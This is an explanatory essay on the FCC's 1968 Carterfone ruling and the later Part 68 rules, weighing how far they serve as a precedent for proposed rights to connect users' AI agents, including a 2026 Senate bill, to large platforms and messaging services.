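# The FCC's 1968 Carterfone decision as a precedent for AI platform interoperability

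## What did the FCC decide in the Carterfone case, and why?

The Carterfone decision is a 1968 ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates interstate telephone service. It struck down a rule by which AT&T, then the country's dominant telephone company, barred customers from connecting their own devices to the telephone network. The case was named after one such device, the Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on an ordinary telephone. Historians often count the ruling among the first breaches in AT&T's monopoly. Some writers on AI policy now cite it as a precedent for a right to connect AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software, such as buying goods), tools and rival models to large platforms. How broadly the precedent applies depends on what the Commission held and which law it relied on.

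### The Bell System and its tariff

AT&T and its associated companies, together known as the Bell System, ran most of the US telephone network and supplied its equipment until 1984. The FCC's *Statistics of Communications Common Carriers* (1970) reports that the Bell companies had 91.1 million of the country's 109.3 million telephones at the end of 1968, or about 83 percent. AT&T also owned a manufacturer, Western Electric, which had 149,000 employees in the 1960s, according to Time's *The Bell Is Ringing*. A ban on outside equipment therefore protected AT&T's sales as well as its network.

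A telephone company was a common carrier, a business legally required to serve the public on just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. It had to file its prices and conditions with the FCC in a tariff, which bound both the company and its customers. In *Carter v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company* (1966), an appeals ruling from earlier in the dispute, Judge John R. Brown of the Fifth Circuit wrote that a filed tariff "is not a mere contract. It is the law." So AT&T had to enforce each condition against every customer until the tariff changed.

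*The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) traces the ban on outside devices to subscriber contracts from as early as 1899 and to Bell's state tariffs from 1913. By 1968 the general clause barred customers from attaching anything "not furnished by the telephone company", whether by wire, by induction or in any other way. Customers who ignored it could lose telephone service. A second clause relaxed the ban for devices that served the customer's convenience, did no harm and made no direct electrical connection. But it did not permit devices that connected a telephone line to another communications channel, as the Carterfone was designed to do.

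### What the Carterfone did

Thomas F. Carter sold and installed radios in Texas, mostly for the oil industry. RCR Wireless reports that he wanted to let a worker at a well site speak directly to executives in New York, without a radio operator relaying the message and getting it wrong.

The Carterfone sat beside the operator's telephone at the base station of a mobile radio system. The FCC's decision, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), describes how it worked. Once a telephone caller and a radio caller had both reached the operator, the operator placed the telephone handset in a cradle on the device. When the telephone caller spoke, a voice-controlled circuit switched on the radio transmitter, which sent the words over the air. When the caller stopped, the radio returned to receiving, and the reply could travel down the telephone line. The operator listened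 on a separate speaker, adjusted the volume and hung up at the end.

The Carterfone linked two-way radios to the telephone network without a wire, using sound and magnetic fields to carry the conversation between the telephone handset and the device's cradle. Carter's company made about 4,500 of the devices from 1959 through 1966 and sold 3,500 to dealers and distributors in the United States and abroad. The telephone companies, which sold and leased their own mobile radio-telephone units, warned subscribers that the tariff prohibited the Carterfone.

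### The Hush-A-Phone ruling

By then a federal appeals court had ruled against the ban once, in a case about a much simpler device, the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone and kept people nearby from overhearing. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and according to Tran, about 40,000 were in use in early 1950, compared with more than 35 million Bell telephones. AT&T nevertheless told vendors and users that the tariff forbade it.

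The manufacturer complained to the FCC in December 1948. Seven years later the Commission sided with AT&T. It accepted that the cup did no physical damage to the network, but found that a person using it for full privacy sounded fainter and somewhat distorted at the other end. The Commission treated this as a detriment to the public.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). Judge David Bazelon pointed out that the muffled voice affected only the two people on the call, and that AT&T did not dispute a subscriber's right to produce the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. He held that it was neither just nor reasonable to forbid a device that did this while leaving the hand free to write. Subscribers had a right to use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". A footnote raised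 a further grievance, which the court did not need to decide: AT&T could sell its own equipment until the Commission intervened, while competitors needed the Commission's permission before selling theirs.

In February 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to cancel any tariff rule that barred the Hush-A-Phone or any other device that did not injure the company's employees, its facilities or the public's use of the service. Read literally, that order should have allowed the Carterfone before Carter had sold one. But AT&T's revised tariff still banned direct electrical connection and interconnecting devices, and the FCC let it take effect. For years afterward, the FCC told people who asked that the ban stood. Two commissioners, dissenting from a stay order (FCC, 1968), recalled that the agency had backed AT&T's reading in a letter as recently as April 1965.

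### From an antitrust suit to the Commission

With the regulator against him, Carter sued AT&T and General Telephone Company of the Southwest, an independent company, in November 1965, seeking triple damages and an injunction. He alleged that they had conspired to keep his device off the market by threatening to cut off his customers' telephones. In *Carter v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1966), Chief Judge Joe Estes of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas put the suit on hold under the doctrine of primary jurisdiction, by which a court lets a specialist agency first decide a question within its expertise. The FCC would judge the tariff, and the court would keep the antitrust issues to decide afterwards.

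The Fifth Circuit agreed in August 1966. It predicted chaos if an antitrust court set aside a tariff that was still valid for regulatory purposes, because the telephone company would have to disconnect Carterfone users who had not sued while continuing to serve those who had.

The case reached the FCC as a referral about one small product. Bernard Strassburg, who ran the Commission's Common Carrier Bureau and had begun to study how computer users wanted to use the telephone network, broadened it. In History of Computer Communications' *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone*, Strassburg recalls treating the case as a way to reopen the whole policy on customers' equipment. The Bureau asked for a new tariff clause that would permit any attachment meeting the Hush-A-Phone formula. It sought only a right to connect things to the telephone, not to replace the telephone itself. State utility regulators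 testified for AT&T, while trade groups from the oil and retail industries intervened on Carter's side.

After a seven-day hearing, the examiner, Chester Naumowicz, found in August 1967 that the Carterfone met a real need and had no material adverse effect on the telephone system. He concluded that banning it in future would be unreasonable, and also discriminatory because the telephone companies allowed their own interconnecting devices. But he declined to find that the ban had been unlawful in the past, largely because the companies had not known that the device was harmless. He also kept the general prohibition on other suppliers' interconnecting devices because he saw a risk that removing it would seriously harm the national network.

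### The Commission's reasoning

On June 26, 1968, the Commission adopted the examiner's findings about the Carterfone and rejected both of his limits. The vote was unanimous, with one commissioner not taking part.

The FCC began with Hush-A-Phone and rather quickly found no material distinction between a cup on a mouthpiece and a device that connects a private radio system to the public network. Yet Bazelon had relied on the fact that the cup affected only two people's conversation, and a link between networks could in principle affect more. The Commission added that it would reach the same result even if Hush-A-Phone did not compel it. It held that a customer who wants to get more out of both a telephone and a private radio should be free to connect them, provided that the connection does not adversely affect the telephone company's operations or the system's usefulness to others. Under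 this rule, known as the Carterfone test, a network owner may bar only harmful devices.

AT&T's tariff failed the test on its face because it "prohibits the use of harmless as well as harmful devices". The tariff was also discriminatory, since AT&T approved its own interconnecting equipment for use on the same lines.

On the question of harm, the Commission found that AT&T had not adequately shown that it needed to prohibit harmless connections in order to run the system. AT&T had objected that Carter's firm was unstable, that the device was not useful, and that customers would blame the telephone company when it failed. The economic historian Peter Temin notes in *Did regulation keep pace with technology?* that the FCC had eagerly accepted such arguments in the 1940s and 1950s, but Strassburg now wanted to know exactly how the network would be harmed. The question was awkward for AT&T because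 plenty of outside equipment was already connected to its lines. Military bases connected theirs without protective devices, television networks sent signals from theirs, and whole independent telephone companies were attached. Temin concedes that these could be called special cases in controlled settings, but they had apparently caused no trouble.

AT&T also made two stronger arguments about the system as a whole. It said it needed absolute control over every part of the network because it was responsible for establishing, operating and improving it. It also said that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, so nobody could guarantee that each part worked properly with the rest. The Commission replied that a telephone system no more needs a single supplier of interconnecting equipment than a space probe needs a single supplier of parts. AT&T could still exclude devices that actually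 caused harm and set reasonable standards for the others, and the Commission thought those powers were enough to protect the network.

AT&T also warned that independent suppliers would resist any network improvement that made their products obsolete. The Commission answered that AT&T would remain free to improve the network and revise its standards accordingly. Manufacturers would then have to meet the new standards, and owners of devices that fell short would have to have them rebuilt or stop using them. The Commission called this a risk of owning such equipment. The right to connect therefore did not guarantee that the terms of connection would stay the same, which is easy to forget when people cite the case in support of outsiders.

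The examiner, Naumowicz, and the Commission largely agreed about the Carterfone itself but disagreed about devices that nobody had yet tested. Naumowicz would have kept those devices off the network until each was shown to be safe. The Commission instead put the burden of showing harm on AT&T. It had no more evidence about the untested devices than he did, but found that the danger he feared "has not been demonstrated to be substantial". The Supreme Court of California likewise later read the case to mean that a ban requires actual harm to the network, or at least a probability of it, and that showing a device might cause harm is not enough.

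### The legal basis and the remedy

The Commission based its ruling on two provisions of the Communications Act of 1934. Section 201(b) requires a carrier's charges, practices and regulations to be just and reasonable, and makes unjust or unreasonable ones unlawful. Section 202(a) forbids a common carrier to discriminate unreasonably or to give anyone an undue preference. In its reasoning, the Commission considered only whether a carrier's rule was reasonable and even-handed. Tran repeats a view that the decision also depended on AT&T's monopoly and the FCC's control over its rate of return. Both facts were true and may well explain why the Commission cared, but neither was part of the opinion's reasoning.

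The FCC struck both clauses outright, rather than only as they applied to the Carterfone, because it reasoned that every other manufacturer would otherwise have to bring its own case. AT&T could propose new terms to keep out harmful devices, and could specify technical standards if it wished. In the meantime, the network still had some protection. The Common Carrier Bureau pointed out that other clauses, which the order left alone, already required customers' equipment not to interfere with telephone service and allowed AT&T to cut off a customer who broke the rules.

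The Commission also held that the ban had always been unlawful. It did not matter that AT&T had not known whether the Carterfone was harmless, because AT&T had barred it without regard to whether it was. The FCC's long acquiescence did not excuse the company either, because AT&T had written the tariff itself and the Commission had only allowed it to take effect. The Commission awarded no damages because nobody had asked for any, but the finding of past illegality was useful to Carter, who had an antitrust suit pending in Texas. The parties later settled that suit. History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, Computer Inquiry I and Deregulation 1967-1968* gives the reported sum as $375,000, compared with the $1.35 million Carter had sought.

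In July 1968 the Commission voted four to two to suspend the order before it took effect, while AT&T and others asked for reconsideration. The dissenters complained in the FCC stay order that nobody had shown irreparable harm. They ironically praised the Tennessee Public Service Commission for its candour in saying that the ruling would cost the telephone company revenue. In September the FCC upheld its decision but still had not written any terms of connection. It left the first draft to AT&T, whose replacement tariffs took effect on January 1, 1969.

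## What did it take to turn the ruling into a working right to connect?

Customers did not gain a general right to plug their own equipment directly into the telephone line until 1977, after the FCC had written technical rules itself and twice defended its authority before a federal appeals court.

### AT&T's replacement tariffs

The new tariffs let customers attach their own terminal equipment (devices at the customer's end of the line, such as telephones, modems and answering machines) and whole private communications systems. The FCC's *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) sets out the conditions, which depended on how a device connected. Devices that used sound or magnetic induction, as the Carterfone did, needed no extra hardware and faced no technical limits for the first year. Devices that made a direct electrical connection needed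 a protective connecting arrangement, a unit that the telephone company supplied and placed between its line and the customer's equipment. Modems, which convert computer data into tones that a telephone line can carry, had their own version, called a data access arrangement. Customers who used AT&T's own modem did not need this unit.

Directly connected devices also had to keep their signals within published limits. For example, the average power reaching the telephone exchange could not exceed about a sixteenth of a milliwatt, and a device could not send energy solely between 2,450 and 2,750 hertz. The long-distance network used a tone in that band to mark a line as idle, so a stray tone could cut off a call or disrupt its billing. Carterfone allowed reasonable standards like these, but a device that met all of them still needed AT&T's unit.

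AT&T kept "network control signaling" almost entirely for itself. This covered dialing, ringing, and the signals the exchange uses to determine whether a line is in use and what to charge. An ordinary dial telephone does all this, so in practice the tariff reserved the telephone itself for AT&T. The few exceptions included military systems, railroads, pipelines and customers in remote or hazardous places.

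### The FCC's response to the complaints

More than two dozen companies, trade groups and government agencies commented on the tariffs. Carter asked the FCC to reject or investigate them, although his device no longer needed AT&T's permission or hardware. The Justice Department wanted the FCC to investigate the signaling rule. But the American Petroleum Institute and the National Retail Merchants Association asked the FCC to accept the tariffs.

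The main objection was that a flat ban on customers' signaling equipment, whether harmful or harmless, repeated the fault the FCC had just condemned. In its order of December 24, 1968, the Commission replied that Carterfone concerned what customers could connect to the telephone system, and that the telephone set was part of that system. AT&T's tariff defined long-distance service as running from one telephone to another, including both telephones. On this view, a right to add something to the service did not include a right to replace part of it. That is a fair reading of the Carterfone facts, but it let AT&T limit the customer's right by how it defined its own service.

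The FCC then said it knew too little to decide whether customers should be able to supply their own signaling equipment. It let the tariffs take effect without approving them and told its staff to hold informal technical conferences. AT&T's restriction stayed in place because the FCC lacked evidence, even though six months earlier the FCC had counted the lack of evidence of harm against AT&T.

Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, dissenting, compared AT&T to an electric company that insisted on supplying every toaster. He objected above all to the procedure, which let AT&T do business under the tariffs while the dispute moved into closed meetings where large companies, but not ordinary telephone users, would have representatives.

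By August 1969 none of the conferences had met. The FCC nevertheless refused the Justice Department's request for a formal investigation in *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. (A.T. & T.), "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969), saying that hearings might take even longer. Because its own staff lacked the technical expertise, the Commission had spent the time arranging for help from the National Academy of Sciences. Johnson dissented again, reporting complaints that customers had trouble obtaining the connecting arrangements. He argued that a slow regulator gives the incumbent time to adapt while the innovator loses its head start.

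### From AT&T's units to registered equipment

On June 14, 1972, the FCC opened a joint proceeding with state regulators to decide whether customers could supply their own protective and signaling equipment. Three federal and four state commissioners sat on its board. According to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*, Bernard Strassburg, still head of the Common Carrier Bureau, made clear that the proceeding would not review Carterfone itself.

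Meanwhile, the state regulators' national association and seventeen state commissions looked for evidence of harm in 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment, using data from AT&T. In April 1973 they concluded that the equipment had damaged the quality of telephone service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. Telephone company equipment fails too, so a count of faults in customers' equipment means little without that comparison.

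A 1974 dispute over a Phonemate answering machine was more awkward for the FCC. AT&T insisted on a protective arrangement, while the Commission assumed that a machine running on four batteries could do no harm. A design error meant that it could, under the right conditions. The two companies settled the dispute by putting protective circuitry inside every machine. AT&T's concern had been justified, but protecting the network did not require a separate telephone company unit.

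In October 1975 the FCC adopted the same approach for equipment in general. A manufacturer could build the protection into its product, show that the product met federal standards, and sell it for direct connection.

### How Part 68 works

The registration rules, known as Part 68, guard against four kinds of harm: electrical hazards to telephone company workers, damage to company equipment, malfunction of billing equipment, and worse service for people who are not on the call. In 1997, the FCC's list of tests for these harms included leakage current, hazardous voltage, signal power and billing protection.

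Manufacturers register models rather than individual units. Once a model is registered, anyone may plug it in, and the local telephone company must allow it. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) calls this duty the fundamental obligation in the rules. Registration is voluntary, but under the original scheme an unregistered device could connect only through a protective arrangement, which limited its market. The telephone companies also had to register their own new equipment, so they could not hold rivals to a stricter test than they met themselves.

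At first the FCC wrote the standards and checked compliance itself, because few people outside the telephone companies understood how devices and the network affected each other. It drew much of the first rulebook, which ran to 112 pages, from the companies' internal standards. When a new technology did not fit the rules, its makers needed a waiver or a formal rule change, as happened with early DSL internet equipment. In November 2000 the FCC adopted its *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001), which moved most of this work to private bodies. Under the current rules, in the eCFR's *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network*, an industry council publishes the technical criteria. A supplier then either obtains a certificate from an accredited private body, which normally tests a single sample, or declares for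 itself that its equipment complies.

Even after a device is approved, the telephone company may temporarily cut off service to protect its network if the device causes harm or the company reasonably concludes that harm is imminent. It must warn the customer where practicable. It must then explain how to complain to the FCC and let the customer fix the problem.

Registration also does not guarantee that a device works well, or at all. The definition of harm excludes effects on the user and the person at the other end of the call, much as Judge Bazelon had done for the Hush-A-Phone, so a telephone can pass even if it makes its owner inaudible. The telephone company must supply technical information about its side of the connection on request, and separate rules cover hearing aids and volume control. Otherwise the FCC left quality to consumer protection law and the market.

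### The states' challenge and the subsidy argument

Some states tried to keep customers' equipment off local lines. North Carolina proposed to allow it only on facilities separate from those that carried calls within the state. People make local and long-distance calls on the same telephone and line, so hardly anyone could have complied. The FCC ruled in 1974 that its connection policy overrode conflicting state rules, and the Fourth Circuit upheld that ruling by two votes to one in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* on April 14, 1976.

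States and telephone companies then challenged registration itself, pointing out that customers used the equipment for local calls more than 97 percent of the time. In March 1977 the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), because how often customers made local calls could not determine whether the states or the federal government had authority over equipment used for both local and interstate calls. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case. The litigation still caused a delay. History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II* reports that manufacturers were to be allowed to supply their own equivalent of the data access arrangement from June 1976, but that the FCC postponed this to June 1, 1977 after AT&T appealed.

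Much of the resistance came from concern about local rates. The state commissions said they priced business switchboards and extension telephones above cost and used the surplus to hold down the price of basic home service. If businesses bought their equipment elsewhere, the surplus would shrink. A study by the state regulators' association estimated the cost to consumers at $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980.

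The court answered that states could still raise the money from services that faced no competition, such as business lines. It also noted that the telephone companies claimed to price the connecting arrangements at cost, so they would lose nothing by giving them up. The companies also could not show that they had lost equipment sales since customers gained the right to connect in 1969.

Judge H. Emory Widener, dissenting, had a good reply to this last point. He argued that few customers would buy a telephone and then rent protective circuitry for it when they could rent a telephone from the company, so the absence of losses so far did not show that direct connection would not hurt revenue. He faulted the FCC for adopting the program without studying its effect on rates, though he could not vouch for the association's estimate, which was a forecast by opponents of the policy. His argument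 also suggests that the 1969 tariffs had given customers little practical choice. The majority's answer about business lines shows that a subsidy could survive competition in equipment, but somebody would have to pay for it more openly.

The industry tried once more to keep the telephone itself. In March 1977 Paul Henson, chairman of United Telecommunications, proposed that every basic line include one telephone owned and maintained by the telephone company, partly to hold down local rates. The FCC declined to adopt the proposal in August 1978.

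### Separating equipment from service

Registration let customers use their own equipment, but telephone companies could still supply equipment as part of a regulated service. The FCC dealt with this in Computer II, an inquiry it opened in August 1976 into where regulated communications ended and data processing began. Its final decision, in 1980, took new customer equipment out of regulated telephone service and required AT&T to sell it through a separate subsidiary. The Commission wanted to stop a company with a telephone monopoly from denying rivals access or undercutting them with predatory prices. AT&T objected that separation would lose the savings from running the businesses together.

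The IT Law Wiki gives January 1, 1983 as the deadline for deregulating new equipment. The D.C. Circuit affirmed the Computer II rules in November 1982, and the Supreme Court declined to review them, as *Illinois Bell Telephone Company v. Federal Communications Commission* later noted. Computer II also removed the basis for the FCC's 1968 argument about the dial telephone, because the telephone was no longer part of the service the telephone company sold.

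### Did the rules create competition?

In its 2000 review, the FCC credited its Part 68 rules with reducing prices and changing the balance of power between telephone companies and manufacturers. It recalled that Western Electric had once made almost all customer equipment, and described a market in which many suppliers sold telephones in a wide range of styles at extremely low prices. However, the FCC was judging its own rules, and it gave no figures for market shares or the fall in prices. In the early 1980s the GAO, the audit office of Congress, also credited FCC decisions with letting competitors into equipment manufacturing, but described the industry as still in transition from a highly concentrated structure.

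Showalter and Edelson, in *Captured Innovation* (January 2025), use the history of the modem to argue that monopolists invent important technologies and then hold them back. Bell Labs engineers built a modem in 1958 for an air defence system, and AT&T began selling its first commercial model the next year. Rivals such as Novation and Vadic later sold modems too, but customers who wanted a direct connection had to pay for AT&T's protective device. Citing an October 1968 trade magazine, Showalter and Edelson put the charge at $10 plus $2 a month, or about $90 and $18 in 2024 dollars. After the courts upheld registration in 1977, Hayes Microcomputer Products entered the market, and in 1981 it released the Smartmodem, which let a computer dial directly.

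In 1969 AT&T had reserved dialing, among other functions, for itself, so the Smartmodem could not have connected directly under the old tariff. Registration therefore probably mattered. But Showalter and Edelson overstate the case when they say that AT&T held off for about 30 years the connections that made modems possible. From 1969 a modem that worked by sound needed no AT&T protective unit, and by January 1972 customers were using more than 10,000 data access arrangements. Personal computers also reached the mass market in 1977, which gave many more people a reason to want a modem. The timing is consistent with either registration or personal computers driving the spread of modems, and the history of one company in one country is not enough to separate their effects.

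Carterfone's own contribution is even harder to isolate, because a comparison of the market in 1968 with the market in 2000 measures the combined effect of the decision and later changes. Carterfone established the principle and made outside equipment lawful, but customers had to pay for an extra unit to connect it. Part 68 removed that requirement and opened the market for the telephone itself. In its 2000 review, the FCC credited those rules, rather than the 1968 decision, with ending the telephone companies' equipment monopoly. Computer II then separated the sale of equipment from the sale of service. The 1984 breakup split the local Bell companies from AT&T and Western Electric, so most local monopolies no longer shared an owner with the largest manufacturer.

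### The campaign for a wireless Carterfone

Part 68 covered wired telephone lines, but mobile carriers remained free to decide which handsets could use their networks. In *The Next Frontier for Openness* (2001), Eli Noam, an economist at Columbia University, called for "a Carterfone for wireless". He pointed out that a handset maker in the United States had to satisfy the carrier as well as the technical standard, whereas in Europe any handset that met the common GSM standard could connect. He expected American carriers to refuse phones that could also use local wireless networks, which would take away paying traffic.

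Unlike the Bell System, the mobile market had six national carriers. A customer who disliked one carrier's terms could try another, which weakens the case for regulation. Noam answered that competition between complete packages does not give an independent manufacturer or software company a way to reach customers. Incompatible standards also made it hard to take a handset from one carrier to another.

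In February 2007 Skype, the internet calling company, asked the FCC to apply Carterfone to mobile networks, so that subscribers could run the communications software and attach the devices of their choice. Later that year the FCC adopted an open-device rule for one block of spectrum it was about to auction, but it left Skype's broader petition pending until 2015 and then dismissed it. Also in 2015, the FCC's Open Internet Order barred broadband providers, including mobile carriers, from blocking harmless devices. The Commission repealed that rule in 2017.

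## Which rights to connect are proposed for AI?

Proposals for AI connection rights fall into three groups. Some would let a person's AI agent use an online platform, such as a shop or a social network, with that person's permission. Others would open AI assistants and messaging services to outside tools, data and rival assistants. A third group would protect companies whose applications run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that another company supplies. Carterfone gave telephone customers the right to add a device to their existing service. A user's agent fits that pattern best, since the user already has an account with the platform. Ellen Goodman, a professor at Rutgers Law School, invokes the case in discussing such agents.

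### Goodman's argument from Carterfone

On June 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large online platforms to work with the AI agents their users choose. Two weeks later, Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, called Carterfone the "regulatory precedent" for interoperability. Interoperability is the ability of different companies' products to work together through a shared interface.

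She pairs the case with number portability, which lets customers keep their telephone number when they change carriers. Portability makes it easier to leave a company, while Carterfone let customers stay with AT&T and use someone else's product with its service. Warner's bill is mostly like Carterfone, because an Amazon customer would keep the Amazon account and use a different shopping agent with it.

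Customers gained a general right to plug in their own telephones only in 1977, so Goodman overstates the scope of Carterfone when she writes that telephone companies had to let users attach interconnecting devices "(like telephones)". This matters for the comparison because Warner's bill would also create a registration scheme, technical standards and a procedure for refusals. The FCC added these to telephone regulation only after the decision, chiefly through Part 68.

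The draft bill does not mention Carterfone, and Goodman does not use the case to support the duties of loyalty that agents would owe their users. She traces those duties to the "information fiduciary", an idea from the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, under which digital platforms would owe their customers obligations like those doctors owe their patients and lawyers owe their clients. Several related proposals also draw on sources other than Carterfone, including the law of agency and the common carrier's duty to serve.

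### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was pending there when lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. The bill kept the title and 25-page length of the June draft, which Senator Mark Warner's office published as the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The main provisions the lawyers describe also match the draft's: a right to appoint an agent, equal interfaces for rival agents, registration, duties to users and review of refusals. The draft sets the finer terms, such as which platforms the Act covers and what they may charge.

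Under the bill, a user could appoint one or more agents to manage purchases, posts, other online interactions and account settings "on the same terms as a user". The agent would get no more access than the user has. Platforms would have to provide a separate interface for agents. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address an agent that operates the user's own browser. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Perplexity's shopping agent, the subject of a lawsuit by Amazon, works this way.

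The June draft covers consumer-facing products that had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Its coverage depends on size, whereas AT&T's duties came from its status as a common carrier. The draft expressly includes AI services, along with social media, online shopping and personal finance. An AI assistant above the threshold would therefore have to admit outside agents that its users chose, so a company whose agent gained access to other platforms might have to open its own assistant too.

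Anyone who offers an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, before the agent could use the interface. The requirement would apply even to people who run an agent only for themselves, which could be a nuisance for users of open-source software. The FTC could let suppliers register by declaring their own compliance. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration.

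Agents would have to protect users' data, follow users' instructions, act with reasonable care and keep real-time records of what they did. They could not benefit at users' expense or use the data for advertising, and users could not waive these protections. The same duties would apply to a platform's own agent. Goodman explains that if an Amazon customer chose Alexa, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served the customer's interests rather than Amazon's.

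Platforms could set reasonable limits on how often and how heavily agents use their systems, and charge for use beyond those limits. Under the June draft, the charge would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and an agent's supplier could ask the FTC to review it. Platforms would also have to set privacy and security standards where reasonably necessary to address a threat, and file them with the FTC for publication.

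A platform that refused an agent under its standards would have to give its reasons to both the FTC and the supplier. The supplier would have a period, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem, and could appeal. The FTC could then grant access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted.

Under the draft, a platform could keep an agent out until the agent's supplier showed that it met the platform's standards. This puts outside suppliers in a weaker position than Carterfone did, when AT&T had the burden of showing harm. The draft also sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, and the delays after 1968 suggest that this could matter as much as the legal test.

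The draft restricts interface changes more than Carterfone did, which left AT&T free to revise its standards. Platforms would have to give reasonable notice of changes, and the law would prohibit any change whose purpose or substantial effect was to unreasonably undermine agents' access. A platform that connected its own agent would also have to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent interface.

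| Issue | Carterfone test and Part 68 | AI AGENT Act, June draft |
|---|---|---|
| What a customer may connect | Devices that do not harm the network or its other users | An agent from a registered supplier, within the user's own access rights |
| Grounds for refusal | Harm, or failure to meet reasonable standards | No registration, repeated fraud or malicious activity, withdrawn consent, or failure to meet privacy and security standards |
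| Approval | Equipment meets published technical criteria | Supplier registers with the FTC; outside certification creates a presumption of compliance |
| Author of the standards | The FCC at first, later an industry council | Each platform for privacy and security; a federal standards agency for shared protocols |
| Cost of connecting | No separate protective unit for registered equipment | Proportionate fees for heavy use |
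| The network owner's own products | Same technical standards as rivals' products | Equivalent interface for rival agents |
| Harm to the device's own user | Outside Part 68's definition of harm | Central to the agent's legal duties |

The last difference makes the Act much harder to administer than Part 68, because no laboratory test can measure loyalty to a user as one can measure leakage current or signal power. Goodman notes that an agent may have to infer what its user wants, and that a plausible mistake may be hard to distinguish from self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products. Suppliers would also have to meet separate security standards at each platform, rather like satisfying many versions of AT&T's 1969 tariff. Shared protocols from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the table, could reduce that burden.

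### Principles for agent access

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for the same right in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They propose principles of delegation, transparency and proportional restriction, which they base on the law of agency and arguments for network neutrality rather than on Carterfone. They write from the perspective of consumers who stand to benefit from agents. Matt Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents.

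Delegation means that someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent. On this argument, the agent exercises the user's right rather than its own, just as a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient exercises the patient's authority. One objection is that platforms can forbid customers to lend their accounts to other people. Pattison and colleagues answer that a borrower might otherwise have paid for access, whereas an AI agent would not have, so the platform loses no sale by admitting it. That answer works for subscriptions, but an agent that skips advertisements can reduce what the platform earns from the user it represents. Pattison and colleagues reply that people can already use software to block advertisements, and that preserving one form of advertising is not a good enough reason to ban agents.

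Platforms would have to disclose which agents they block and why, and agents would have to identify themselves and the users who authorized them. On sites that people can visit anonymously, an agent could show that it was authorized without naming anyone.

Proportional restriction comes closest to the Carterfone test. A platform could restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, such as server load, fraud, or a threat to safety or other people's privacy. The measure would have to suit its purpose, be the least restrictive way to achieve it, and have benefits that justified its costs. In exceptional cases, a platform could also reserve a space, such as a support group, for humans. It could not block agents to lock in users or protect its own agent from competition.

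The requirement to choose the least restrictive means goes further than Carterfone, which let AT&T set reasonable standards. The proposal's standard for evidence of harm, however, is close to Carterfone's. Pattison and colleagues would accept records of past incidents and safety tests that establish a credible way for harm to occur, but not speculation. The Supreme Court of California made a similar distinction when it interpreted Carterfone.

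They doubt that existing law could create a general right of access. The FTC has little room to establish one by rule, and in *Trinko* (2004) the US Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to aid competitors. The FTC might still act against a platform that secretly degraded agents while leading customers to expect full access. They consider transparency requirements the most plausible aim for new legislation.

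Boulos has also argued for a wider right, covering people's data and the systems they depend on. His example in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (2025) is Salesforce, which changed its terms to stop companies such as the AI search provider Glean from using data in Slack, its workplace messaging service. He thinks antitrust law is too narrow because it corrects abuses of monopoly, while many platforms without a monopoly also refuse access. His argument therefore needs a right that applies across an industry, and Carterfone gives it only limited support because the case concerned one dominant telephone company.

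### Opening messaging services and AI assistants

A messaging service can also shut out rival assistants. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) reports that Meta blocked them from WhatsApp in favour of its own. The Italian Competition Authority and the European Commission responded with interim measures, which are meant to limit damage before a final decision.

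FitzGerald warns that Meta's conduct was unusually visible, and that a platform that never admits rivals can achieve the same result without attracting scrutiny. For such a platform, Carterfone, which FitzGerald does not cite, would be a more useful model than the WhatsApp case, because AT&T's ban was already decades old when the FCC struck it down.

The AI AGENT Act might not cover the WhatsApp dispute. The right it creates belongs to a user who appoints an agent to manage the user's own account. A chatbot that people message as they would any other contact is a party to the conversation and need not represent anyone. A right for such chatbots to reach WhatsApp users would be closer to a right to do business over the network than to a right to attach a device.

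The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared technical standard for connecting AI applications, such as assistants, to outside tools and data. The operator of a calendar service, for example, can build one MCP connection that any assistant supporting the protocol can use. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, the payments company Block, the Linux Foundation and others created the Agentic AI Foundation to bring agent standards such as MCP into one organization.

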